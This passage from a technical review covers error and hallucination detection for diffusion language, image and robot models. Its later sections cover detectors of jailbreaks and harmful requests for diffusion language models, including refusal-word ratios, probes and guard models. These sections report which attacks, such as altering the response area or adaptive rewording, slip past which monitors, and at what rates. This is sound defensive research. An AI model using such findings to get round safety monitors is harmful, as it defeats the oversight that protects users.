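| Number of passes | how long the sampler took | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
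| Drift | how far intermediate guesses differ in meaning from the final answer | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities at the last pass | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| KLE | disagreement among several separate answers | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Perplexity, computed as for an autoregressive model, is close to useless for flagging false text. It uses the probabilities from the last pass, when nearly all the text is in place, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty in earlier passes. Perplexity under a reference model, GPT-2, did no better, because it reflects how fluent an answer is, and false answers are often fluent. Its mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5's answers was 0.05, and on three datasets it tended to rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones.

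Commit probability beats both forms of the ELBO on all three masked models. For these models, it is in effect the log-likelihood from exact replay in *DUEL* divided by length (−0.27 for "She sells fish on Fridays"). It therefore follows the sampler's own order, unlike the ELBO. Noise in the ELBO estimates is probably not the main reason the ELBO scores lower, since Vazhentsev and colleagues found that 128 draws usually gave no better results than 16. Commit probability also needs no extra runs of the network.

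Dividing the ELBO by length lowers the mean PRR from 0.26 to 0.16 for LLaDA-1.5 but raises it from 0.24 to 0.36 for Dream. The changes are larger on some datasets. Dream's PRR rises from 0.00 to 0.45 on translations from French, while LLaDA-1.5's falls from 0.31 to 0.09 on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. An operator would need graded answers from the model in question to decide whether to divide by length.

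Performance also depends on the task. Across the four models, commit probability scored between 0.43 and 0.68 on TriviaQA, but only between 0.03 and 0.18 on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. A summary can contain one invented detail among many correct words, and averaging over tokens dilutes that detail's effect.

These signals detect bad outputs better than chance, but they are too weak to rely on alone. For DiffusionGemma, commit probability had an average AUROC of 0.635, slightly higher than the 0.631 for a more elaborate method described below. At that AUROC, if scores for good and bad answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of good answers would catch only about 12% of bad ones.

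KLE (kernel language entropy) has a higher mean PRR than any single diffusion signal on the three masked models. It samples several answers to the same question, measures how similar they are in meaning, and computes an entropy from those similarities, without using the model's probabilities. On DiffusionGemma, however, trajectory entropy scores higher than KLE (0.35 against 0.30) and needs only one answer.

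### Combining probability with drift

Generating several answers would cancel a fast model's speed advantage, so Vazhentsev and colleagues used the intermediate guesses from a single run instead. They calculated drift, the average difference in meaning between the final answer and the denoiser's best guess at the full text on each pass. A separate network, trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, measured each difference.

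A theorem shows that the expected drift is never larger than the masked training loss, assuming a perfectly calibrated model and a perfect judge of meaning. This gives little reason to expect a good ranking of answers, because drift can't exceed 1, while the loss, summed over tokens, can reach dozens of nats for a long answer. The theorem also holds only on average over many texts.

Their method, D-CoCoA, multiplies drift by a measure of improbability. It has two versions:

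- D-CoCoA-L = negative log commit probability per token × drift within each block
- D-CoCoA-G = negative ELBO per token × drift of the whole text × number of passes

Suppose two answers have the same average commit log-probability, −0.4, meaning the sampler was equally confident when it fixed their tokens. If the first has a drift of 0.1 and the second 0.5, D-CoCoA-L gives them detection scores of 0.04 and 0.20. The second answer looks more doubtful because its meaning changed more during sampling.

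| Method | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit probability alone | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA-L | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| D-CoCoA-G | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| KLE | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

For DiffusionGemma, D-CoCoA-G uses commit probability instead of the ELBO. Drift helps a lot on Dream but makes almost no difference to D-CoCoA-L elsewhere.

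The stronger argument for D-CoCoA-L is that it needs little computation. On TriviaQA, it added about 0.2 trillion arithmetic operations per answer, compared with 95 trillion for KLE. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems with longer answers, it added 3.9 trillion, compared with 1,870 trillion for KLE. KLE therefore uses more than 450 times as much added computation for a gain of 0.01 on LLaDA-1.5, though the gain on ReFusion is 0.08. An operator who can generate one extra answer per question can average drift with the difference between the two answers. This raised D-CoCoA-L from 0.35 to 0.37 on LLaDA-1.5, and two extra answers raised it to 0.38.

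The ELBO contributes little to D-CoCoA. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced it with commit probability in D-CoCoA-G, the mean for LLaDA-1.5 stayed at 0.33. The ELBO did better on translations from German (0.53 against 0.40) but worse on TriviaQA (0.36 against 0.49) and GSM8k (0.19 against 0.28). In D-CoCoA-L, the mean fell from 0.35 to 0.29 when the total ELBO replaced commit probability, and to 0.19 when the ELBO per token replaced it. Since the ELBO also takes 16 extra runs of the network, commit probability is the better default.

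The ELBO is more useful as a replacement for the autoregressive probability in methods borrowed from autoregressive models. CoCoA, the method on which D-CoCoA is based, multiplies an answer's improbability by its disagreement with other sampled answers. On LLaDA-1.5, it scored 0.21 with the autoregressive probability and 0.38 with the ELBO. The latter was the highest mean for that model, matched only by scores that used extra samples.

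Vazhentsev and colleagues say the ELBO consistently improves results across all methods and datasets, but their own results for Dream include exceptions. The PRR of semantic entropy on Dream fell from 0.26 to 0.15 when its probabilities came from the ELBO. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group, the remedy suggested by the earlier example of the shop's opening time. This helps only if the probability of each phrasing is reasonably accurate.

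### Detectors that read the denoising trajectory

The signals described so far use a fixed formula to reduce the whole generation to one number. Other researchers train a network to find the parts of the denoising trajectory that indicate an error. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, began by examining how wrong answers develop. When they asked a model for the short actor who stars in the comedy series *Life's Too Short*, its guess was "Hugh Mack" at step 40, "Tom F." at step 43 and "Tom Hardy" at the end. The correct answer is Warwick Davis. Other wrong answers alternated between true and false content, and some stayed the same throughout.

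TraceDet takes the entropy of every token's prediction at every pass as input. A small transformer learns which passes are informative and masks the others, and a classifier then estimates the probability that the answer is false. Training requires answers labelled as true or false, but no labels for individual passes.

Padding is a weakness of this input. A diffusion model fills a fixed number of positions, so a three-word answer in a space of 128 tokens is mostly end-of-text symbols. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) removes these symbols and records the average entropy, the highest entropy and the average of the few highest entropies at each pass. One network, trained only on correct answers, predicts from the question how these numbers should fall during generation. A second network compares the prediction with the actual values. In wrong answers, entropy often stalls or rises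 again near the end. Removing the padding raised the AUROC for LLaDA-8B on TriviaQA from 0.748 to 0.866.

DeMTS (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full grid of entropies, with one value for each position and pass. It also uses the model's internal embeddings, which an operator can read only with access to the network. Position 7 may hold a name in one answer and a comma in another, so DeMTS first learns to group positions that play similar roles, then tracks how the groups change and affect each other.

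The fourth detector, TRE, needs no training. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use only the tokens that the sampler fills at each pass:

TRE = Σₜ (t/T) × Σ Hₜ(i), where the inner sum covers the positions i filled at pass t.

Here T is the number of passes and Hₜ(i) is the entropy of the prediction at position i. A token filled at pass 60 of 64 has a weight of 0.94, and one filled at pass 6 has a weight of 0.09. This measure is similar to commit probability, but it uses entropy instead of the chosen token's log-probability, takes a sum instead of an average, and gives late passes more weight.

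The table gives average AUROCs over three question-answering datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA, with generation lengths of 64 and 128. HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and CommonsenseQA is multiple choice. For the last column, the researchers trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on another.

| Detector | Needs labels | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | On a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
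| TraceDet | yes | 0.720 | 0.808 | 0.663 |
| DynHD | yes | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.729 |
| DeMTS | yes | 0.873 | 0.874 | 0.735 |
| TRE | no | 0.827 | 0.811 | no training |

All three trained detectors lose accuracy on a new dataset. Detectors transferred less well between multiple-choice and open questions, in either direction, than DynHD did from TriviaQA to HotpotQA (0.854). An operator whose users may ask about any topic can't train a detector on each one, so TRE may be the better choice despite its lower AUROC in the main test.

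TRE works mainly because it uses only the tokens being filled in each pass. On TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.640 for the average entropy of all tokens in the last 30% of passes. Using the same tokens as TRE but weighting all passes equally gave 0.811. Because TRE is a sum, it also grows with the number of tokens in the answer, so length may account for part of the result. Weng and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that an answer with more uncertain content is riskier.

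The comparison between detectors is less controlled than it looks in the table. All four papers report identical AUROCs for TraceDet and the older methods, so the later papers probably copied them. But DynHD labeled answers with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human judges 94% of the time, while DeMTS used the much smaller Qwen3-8B. DynHD's test sets contained 300 answers each. If half of those are wrong, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.85 is about 0.02, so small differences on a single dataset could be due to chance.

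Vazhentsev and colleagues retested two of these detectors, TraceDet and DynHD, under other conditions and found that they mostly lost their advantage. The researchers trained both on up to 1,000 labelled examples from each test's own dataset. On LLaDA-1.5, TraceDet and DynHD had mean PRRs of 0.28 and 0.29, below the 0.33 of commit probability, which uses no labels. On Dream, they scored 0.42 and 0.39, ahead of commit probability at 0.38. Results on the other two models were mixed. DynHD also lost its lead over TraceDet on TriviaQA with LLaDA-1.5, scoring 0.30 against 0.42. TriviaQA answers in this test had at most 20 tokens, which left less padding for DynHD to remove and may explain part of the change.

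Labels helped more when the detector had better inputs than entropy. TAD, a detector that learns from the model's attention weights and token probabilities, had average scores ranging from 0.37 to 0.43 across the four models. It was designed for autoregressive models, and it also needs labelled examples from the same dataset.

### Images between two modes

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of mistake in image generators that comes directly from how a denoiser works. The models sometimes produced samples in the empty space between two nearby modes, which are clusters of similar training examples. These samples included images with combinations of simple shapes that never occurred in training.

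A single pixel shows why. Suppose its value in the training images is always −1 or 1, equally often. The ideal denoiser's estimate of the clean value is

x̂ = tanh(aₜxₜ / bₜ²).

At a low noise level, with bₜ = 0.1, this function is almost a step, rising from −0.96 to 0.96 as the noised pixel goes from −0.02 to 0.02. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope. It then maps noised values near zero to estimates near zero, so the sampler can finish on a mid-grey pixel, which no training image contains. In a larger image, the same effect could blend two positions of a finger into an extra finger.

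The denoiser's estimates tend to be unstable when this happens. A pixel that is settling on 1 might have successive estimates of 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, which have a variance of 0.000025. A pixel caught between the modes might have estimates of −0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which have a variance of 0.065. Aithal and colleagues therefore measured how much the predicted clean image varies over a range of late steps and discarded samples with high variance. On their synthetic datasets, this removed over 95% of the hallucinated samples and kept 96% of the valid ones.

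Those figures are much better than any of the text results, but the task was easier. In the synthetic data, the modes are cleanly separated, and software can check whether a sample lies between them. Photographs vary continuously in many ways, so the estimates can also change late in the process because two textures fit equally well. A threshold that works on simple shapes might wrongly flag fur and foliage in a photograph.

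This detector resembles drift in text, since both compare successive guesses at the finished output. Neither requires the likelihood of the result. The variance is across steps, unlike the posterior variance that the image detector EigenScore uses. (The uncertainty study also includes a method called EigenScore, but that one compares the internal embeddings of several sampled answers.)

### Robot failures and conformal thresholds

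A robot controlled by a diffusion model repeatedly observes the scene, generates a short sequence of movements and carries it out. One error can put the robot in a situation that is not in the model's training data, which makes another error more likely. A detector must raise the alarm early, because a warning is of little use once the task has failed.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a method that learns to detect robot failures from successful runs alone. At each moment, it reduces the robot's observations or planned movements to one number and raises an alarm if that number is too high. The researchers tested many ways to compute this number. Some were networks trained for the purpose, and others were formulas applied to the robot's output, such as measures of how smooth or consistent its movements are. The trained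 networks worked more reliably, and a new flow-based density estimator did particularly well. Overall, FAIL-Detect found failures more accurately and sooner than earlier detectors.

So a likelihood-type score can perform best in robotics, but this one comes from a separate model trained to recognise familiar situations. It is closer to the detectors that flag unfamiliar images than to the ELBO of a generated movement, and it doesn't directly measure whether the next movement is good.

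The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns any detection score into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. The operator collects n successful runs that the detector didn't learn from and records the highest score in each. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest score of all. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding all the others is at most 1 in 20. A false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs. The threshold can also vary during a task, since some stages naturally have higher scores than others.

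This guarantee holds for any score, whatever its distribution, but only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. It no longer holds if someone moves the camera or changes the lighting. It also covers only false alarms, so a score made of random numbers would satisfy it while catching about 5% of failures. The same calculation could set a threshold for commit probability from a set of correct answers, as long as future questions resemble those in the set.

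Unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure. A robot may never have seen a red tablecloth and still pick up the cup. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) address this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, which presents a detector called FIPER. It combines two signals:

1. To measure how unfamiliar the scene is, one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. Its copying error is usually larger on unfamiliar ones.
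2. To measure how uncertain the next movements are, the software samples several sequences for the same observation and computes an entropy from how widely they spread.

FIPER averages each signal over a short time window, sets both thresholds by conformal prediction on successful runs, and raises an alarm only if both signals exceed their thresholds. A red tablecloth alone triggers only the first signal, and a robot that could go around an obstacle on either side may trigger only the second. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods, and it was better at ignoring harmless changes. It doesn't use likelihood. Like KLE for text, it measures disagreement between repeated samples, which takes less computation for a short movement than for a long answer.

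### Errors made with confidence

Apart from the measures of unfamiliar scenes, the successful signals mostly detect low confidence when a token is fixed, guesses that keep changing, or samples that differ from each other. An ELBO computed on the finished output omits some of this information, but instability alone isn't always a better signal than the ELBO. On LLaDA-1.5, drift (0.20) and the number of times the top guess changed (0.17) both did worse than the ELBO (0.26), and only commit probability was clearly better.

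All of these tests miss errors when the model is confidently and consistently wrong. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790. The model's guess was Philadelphia at steps 8, 31 and 59 and in the final answer, but the correct answer is New York. If the denoiser gave "Philadelphia" a probability of 0.97 at every pass, the commit log-probability would be −0.03, the entropy would be close to zero, and there would be almost no drift. Sampling ten more answers would mostly produce Philadelphia again, so KLE would miss the error too.

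Training on labels doesn't solve this if the detector sees only entropies, because the trajectories of confident answers look the same whether the answers are true or false. Qian and colleagues note that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are often confident. Weng and colleagues warn that TRE may fail when uncertainty doesn't match factual correctness.

These signals can also miss errors in images and robot actions. An image model trained on badly drawn hands may estimate a six-fingered hand early in sampling and never change that estimate, so the variance stays low. A robot in a familiar kitchen may plan the same movement in every sample, yet close its gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup. Detecting errors like these in text, images or robot actions requires information from outside the generator, such as an encyclopedia entry, a program that counts fingers or a sensor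 that detects whether the gripper is holding anything.

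## Do these signals flag harmful text from diffusion language models?

Harmful text is often likely given the request, so low probability is a poor sign of harm. But developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training affects a model's predictions before it writes anything. The best-tested detectors for diffusion language models measure these effects, either in the probabilities of certain words or in the network's internal activations. Most of these detectors are trained and tested on whether the request is harmful rather than whether the answer is.

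### Refusal words before the first token

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, use a masked model's first run, when the whole answer is still blank, to measure whether it is leaning towards a refusal. Their step-0 ratio is

R₀ = Σ P_ref(i) / Σ P_comp(i), summed over all blanks i.

P_ref(i) is the total probability of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", at blank i. P_comp(i) is the same for 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here". Suppose P_ref averages 0.24 and P_comp averages 0.02 for a harmful request, while the averages for a harmless one are 0.06 and 0.03. The ratio of P_ref to P_comp is then 12 for the harmful request and 2 for the harmless one. On LLaDA-8B, a threshold of 5.01 wrongly flags 5% of ordinary requests, and it would flag only the harmful request here.

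The ratio compares the probability of words that signal refusal with the probability of words that signal compliance, and leaves out all other words. It is not a plain likelihood, because it is computed before any output exists and would not change if the probabilities of both groups were halved. Someone must also choose the words, or provide labelled prompts from which software can choose them.

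The main tests used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with further checks on LLaDA-1.5 and LLaDA-MoE-7B, which uses only part of its network for each token. The harmful requests were 400 from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench. The harmless requests were 200 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 250 XSTest prompts that only sound dangerous. Bach and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Two of the jailbreaks, called A and B here, alter the response area before generation starts, and a third interferes during generation. The table gives AUROCs for the step-0 ratio.

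| Kind of request | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Interference during generation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Response area altered, method A | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Response area altered, method B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The ratio detects direct requests fairly well, and its AUROC is even higher in later tables of the same paper, at 0.94 for LLaDA-8B and 0.96 for Dream-7B. Interference during generation doesn't change the result because the software has already computed the ratio by then. Altering the response area makes the ratio fail completely, and method B reverses the ranking.

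The word lists should contain words the model often uses. In a smaller test on LLaDA-8B, replacing the lists with synonyms that the model seldom produces lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, while a short list of very common words raised it to 0.95. For Chinese requests, the English lists gave an AUROC of 0.80, and new lists that software picked from 50 harmful and 50 harmless Chinese prompts raised it to 0.96.

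The ratio measures the model's tendency to refuse, which limits its value as an alarm. LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B already refuse 60% to 80% of direct harmful requests, and flagging these prevents no harm. An alarm needs to catch the harmful requests that the model would answer. Bach and colleagues label requests rather than answers, so their AUROCs don't show how many of those the ratio catches.

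### How fast the predictions change

Two more signals track the predictions during generation, in case an attack has disguised the starting point. The first uses logits, the raw numbers the network converts into probabilities. At each step, the software compares the logits at every remaining blank with those at the start, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then fits a line to the average similarity over the first half of the steps. A fall from 1.00 to 0.92 gives a steeper slope than a fall to 0.98, so it looks more suspicious.

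The second signal is the slope of the refusal-to-compliance balance. At each step, the software adds up the logs of the refusal-to-compliance ratio at every blank, then fits a line to these sums over the first quarter of the steps. A steep fall means the model is quickly moving from refusal words to compliance words.

Bach and colleagues justify both with a lower bound on how much the predictions must move. If the summed log ratio falls from +δ to −δ between times t₁ and t₂, a measure of the total movement, which they call kinetic energy, is at least

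4δ² / ((t₂ − t₁) · M · G²).

M is the largest number of blanks during that time, and G is the greatest sensitivity of the log ratio to changes in the predictions. Doubling δ quadruples the minimum movement, and halving the time doubles it. A successful attack requires at least this much movement, but fast movement doesn't establish an attack, since predictions can also change quickly while a model writes difficult but harmless text. The bound also equates a successful attack with a shift between two lists of words, and a model could write harmful text using few words from either.

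The next table gives AUROCs for the three signals and their combination. The last column gives the share of harmful requests the software catches by flagging any request for which at least one signal exceeds its threshold, with at most 10% false alarms in total.

| Model and request | Step-0 ratio | Similarity slope | Balance slope | Combined | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, direct | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 78% |
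| LLaDA-8B, interference | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 89% |
| LLaDA-8B, method A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 26% |
| LLaDA-8B, method B | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 20% |
| Dream-7B, direct | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 82% |
| Dream-7B, interference | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 96% |
| Dream-7B, method A | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Dream-7B, method B | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 70% |

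The combined detector's AUROC is always at least 0.83, but on LLaDA-8B it catches only about a quarter of the method A attacks and a fifth of the method B attacks. With at most 5% false alarms, it catches 14% and 8%. Combining the signals also makes direct requests harder to detect, because the two slopes add mostly noise for those requests. A combination trained on labelled attacks catches 57% and 54% of the two altered-response attacks on LLaDA-8B, but the share of method A attacks caught on Dream-7B falls from 91% to 78%.

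An older check from the defence method DiffuGuard compares the network's internal state for the altered input with its state for the original request. It perfectly detected both attacks that alter the response area (AUROC 1.00) but did no better than guessing on the other requests. An operator who has the original request may therefore not need the slopes to detect these two attacks.

The detection rate depends on the answer length and block size the operator chooses. With LLaDA-8B, the detector caught 82% of direct requests when answers were 64 tokens long but only 32% when they were 512 tokens long. With Dream-7B, it caught 94% of method A attacks when the model generated 256 tokens as a single block but only 16% when the model used blocks of 32. The effect of block size matters for newer models such as LLaDA2.0, which generate text in small blocks.

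Bach and colleagues also varied the strength and timing of two known attacks. The versions that escaped detection produced only fragments with no usable harmful content. However, they changed only one setting at a time and did not try to optimise an attack against the detector. The paper leaves open whether a prompt could avoid the listed words and still get a harmful answer.

### Closeness to a probe's decision boundary

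Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) instead of choosing words by hand. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers and predicts "unsafe" if the sum is above zero. The sum's distance from zero is called the margin.

D²-Monitor, the detector of Liu and colleagues, applies a linear probe at every denoising step and counts the steps where the margin is small. For example, the margins over eight steps might be 0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.1. If "small" means within 0.35 of zero, four of these margins are small. With a limit of three, D²-Monitor would then run a larger probe on only the stretch of steps where the small margins occurred. If the count were within the limit, the linear probe would decide by majority vote over all steps.

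Liu and colleagues first tried to identify difficult cases from token entropy and confidence, which also help to flag false text. They measured the linear probe's performance on different groups of cases by F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe cases caught. It was 10 to 14 points lower for cases with at least one small margin than for cases with none. The gap reached about 30 points between cases with the fewest hesitant steps and those with the most. Entropy and confidence separated easy from difficult cases less clearly than these measures did.

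The margin predicts the probe's mistakes better than entropy does because it measures how close the probe is to changing its answer, while entropy measures how unsure the model is about its next words. The comparison doesn't test how well entropy alone would detect harm.

Across four LLaDA models, D²-Monitor beat all eight other probes in every test. The table gives F1 scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation are collections of labelled prompts, and OpenAI-Moderation was used only for testing. Llama Guard is a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text. The version tested here has 1 billion parameters and was further trained on the same data as the probes.

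| Trained on → tested on | Linear probe, last step | Best other probe | D²-Monitor | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix → same | 86.6 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| ToxicChat → same | 76.0 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 66.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
| WildGuardMix → OpenAI-Moderation | 66.4 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 74.5 |

D²-Monitor nearly matches Llama Guard on familiar data with less than 0.05% of its parameters. It does clearly worse on new data, even though Liu and colleagues used labelled examples from that data to set its thresholds. The labels describe the prompts, so D²-Monitor learns to recognise harmful requests rather than harmful answers.

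### What the blanks contain before generation

The step-0 ratio fails when an attack alters the response area, but the hidden states of the blanks there may still contain useful information. In *Beyond the Prompt* (ICML 2026), Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained two linear classifiers on 2,048 labelled requests, one using the average hidden state over the prompt and the other using the average over the blank answer. Their detector, ReFuse, takes a weighted average of the two scores and refuses the request if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, it would refuse a request that both classifiers score at 0.4, though neither would flag it at the usual cutoff of 0.5.

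The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on LLaDA-8B. An attack counts as successful only if the detector does not flag it and a separate classifier labels the answer harmful.

| Kind of attack | No detector | Prompt only | Blanks only | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 13.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Automatically reworded request | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Request hidden in a harmless-looking task | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
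| Response area altered, method A | 67.2 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Response area altered, method B | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Average over nine kinds | 63.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 |

The blanks are most useful against method B, which defeats both the step-0 ratio and the prompt classifier. The studies use different measures, but together they suggest that the network's state before generation contains signs of this attack that the balance between refusal and compliance words does not capture.

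ReFuse refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, refusals rose from 12.2% to 15.6%. Results were weaker on Dream-7B, where the average attack success rate fell from 44.3% to 13.2%, but requests hidden in harmless-looking tasks still succeeded 87% of the time. On LLaDA-8B, when the attacking software had access to the detector's score and could keep rewording its requests, it got a harmful answer for 11% of the attack goals within nine rounds.

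### Treating harm as unfamiliar text

All the trained probes need examples of harmful requests. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to do without them by treating safety as out-of-distribution detection. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three separate networks to embed the meaning of each one. For each new prompt, they compute four measures per network of how well it fits among its neighbours, such as whether it lies close to any safe prompt. A simple model fitted only to safe prompts then flags unusual values among the resulting 12 numbers.

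The table shows results for one of the two versions they tested. False alarms are the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. The last column is for a Gaussian mixture that measures density directly on one network's embeddings.

| Harmful texts from | AUROC | False alarms | AUROC, density of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.728 |
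| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.630 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.274 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.416 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.230 |

The other version had false-alarm rates of 67% on HarmBench and 81% on XSTest, far too high for a working chatbot, while the rates in the first two rows are excellent. The kind of text probably explains much of the difference. OffensEval and Davidson consist of tweets, but the safe examples in every test are instructions and questions for a chatbot. A detector could therefore score well on the tweets just by distinguishing tweets from instructions, and the test included no harmless tweets to rule this out. HarmBench requests look like ordinary instructions apart from their subject.

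The last column comes closest to flagging requests by density alone, and it tends to rank harmful requests as less anomalous than safe ones in all four harmful collections. The method of Ganguly and colleagues does better by using several measures of fit, but it has the same weakness when harmful requests resemble safe ones.

### Perplexity filters for autoregressive models

Likelihood was one of the first signals used to detect jailbreaks of autoregressive chatbots. A perplexity filter runs the user's prompt through a second language model and blocks the prompt if its perplexity is too high. This made sense when many automated attacks added strings of odd characters that no person would write.

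*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia et al., 2025) compared such a filter with newer methods on six models. Against one automated attack that writes natural-looking prompts, the filter's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82. Against handwritten jailbreaks it was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Against one attack that exploits kinds of text missing from safety training, it was 0.007 for Llama 2 7B and 0.027 for Vicuna 7B, so almost every attack had *lower* perplexity than the harmless prompts. The same inversion occurred in the earlier example of house numbers and photographs.

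Their own detector uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, so it is an autoregressive analogue of the step-0 ratio. Confidence alone was unreliable, with an AUROC on the automated attack that ranged from 0.05 to 0.89 depending on the model. Adding a short, encouraging instruction to the prompt and flattening the probabilities before measuring confidence raised the AUROC to between 0.75 and 0.96.

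These filters check the prompt, while a likelihood alarm for a diffusion model would check the answer. An odd-looking prompt can lead to a fluent answer, so even good results on prompts would be little evidence that the ELBO of the answer reveals harm.

### The missing test of the ELBO

No published study appears to have tested the plain ELBO as a detector of harmful text from a diffusion language model. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because such a test would be the most direct way to check whether a model's own likelihood can flag its unsafe outputs.

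The nearest substitute is LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built from LLaDA-8B. They trained the model on 40,000 labelled examples to predict masked words in a text when it also sees the label "safe" or "unsafe". The detection score for a text x is

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe),

with each term estimated from masked words. Suppose a text has an estimated log-likelihood of −120 with the label "unsafe" and −126 with "safe". The score is 6, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8% that the text is unsafe if both labels are equally common. A long or unusual text lowers both estimates by similar amounts, so most of the effect cancels.

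LLaDA-Guard works about as well as the best conventional safety classifiers. Across three collections of prompts and three of answers, its average F1 was 84.9, compared with 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking texts across all thresholds, but LLaDA-Guard's confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of about 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for Qwen3Guard.

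But this score is a likelihood ratio learned from labels, the kind of score that the Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies, and its success isn't evidence that either likelihood works alone. By default, the software computes the two terms by masking 15% of the tokens three times instead of sampling every masking level. Most of the text therefore stays visible, and the sum doesn't bound the log-likelihood as a standard ELBO estimate would. The answers also came from existing test collections, not from the model being monitored.

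A direct test would need harmful and harmless answers that one diffusion model generated for the same prompts. Comparing answers of similar length would prevent the ELBO from merely separating short refusals from long replies, and exact replay could show whether any failure came from the bound. The test would take little compute, because scoring 1,000 answers with 128 random draws each takes 128,000 runs of the network, as many as generating 1,000 answers of 128 tokens one token at a time.

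## Can likelihood show that an output did not come from the intended model?

Likelihood is better suited to detecting off-policy outputs than harmful ones, because an off-policy output comes from a different distribution, while harmful and harmless answers can come from the same one. The intended distribution is the model itself with its usual sampling settings, so the operator can compute it without having to decide which content is acceptable.

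A provider may save money by substituting a smaller model or by rounding the intended model's weights to 4 bits each (quantisation). Someone may edit the text afterwards, or a software fault may change the temperature, a setting that controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. Many of these changes are too small to make the text improbable under the intended model, so an operator usually has to compare two likelihoods rather than one.

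### Comparing two models on the same text

If the operator can guess the substitute, the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best test uses the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = log p_intended(x) − log p_substitute(x).

The log-likelihood ratio between the intended model and the substitute is positive on average for text from the intended model and negative on average for text from the substitute. The background-model corrections for unfamiliar data use a similar ratio, but they require a guess about what the anomalies look like. In this test, the second distribution comes from a particular model that the operator may be able to run.

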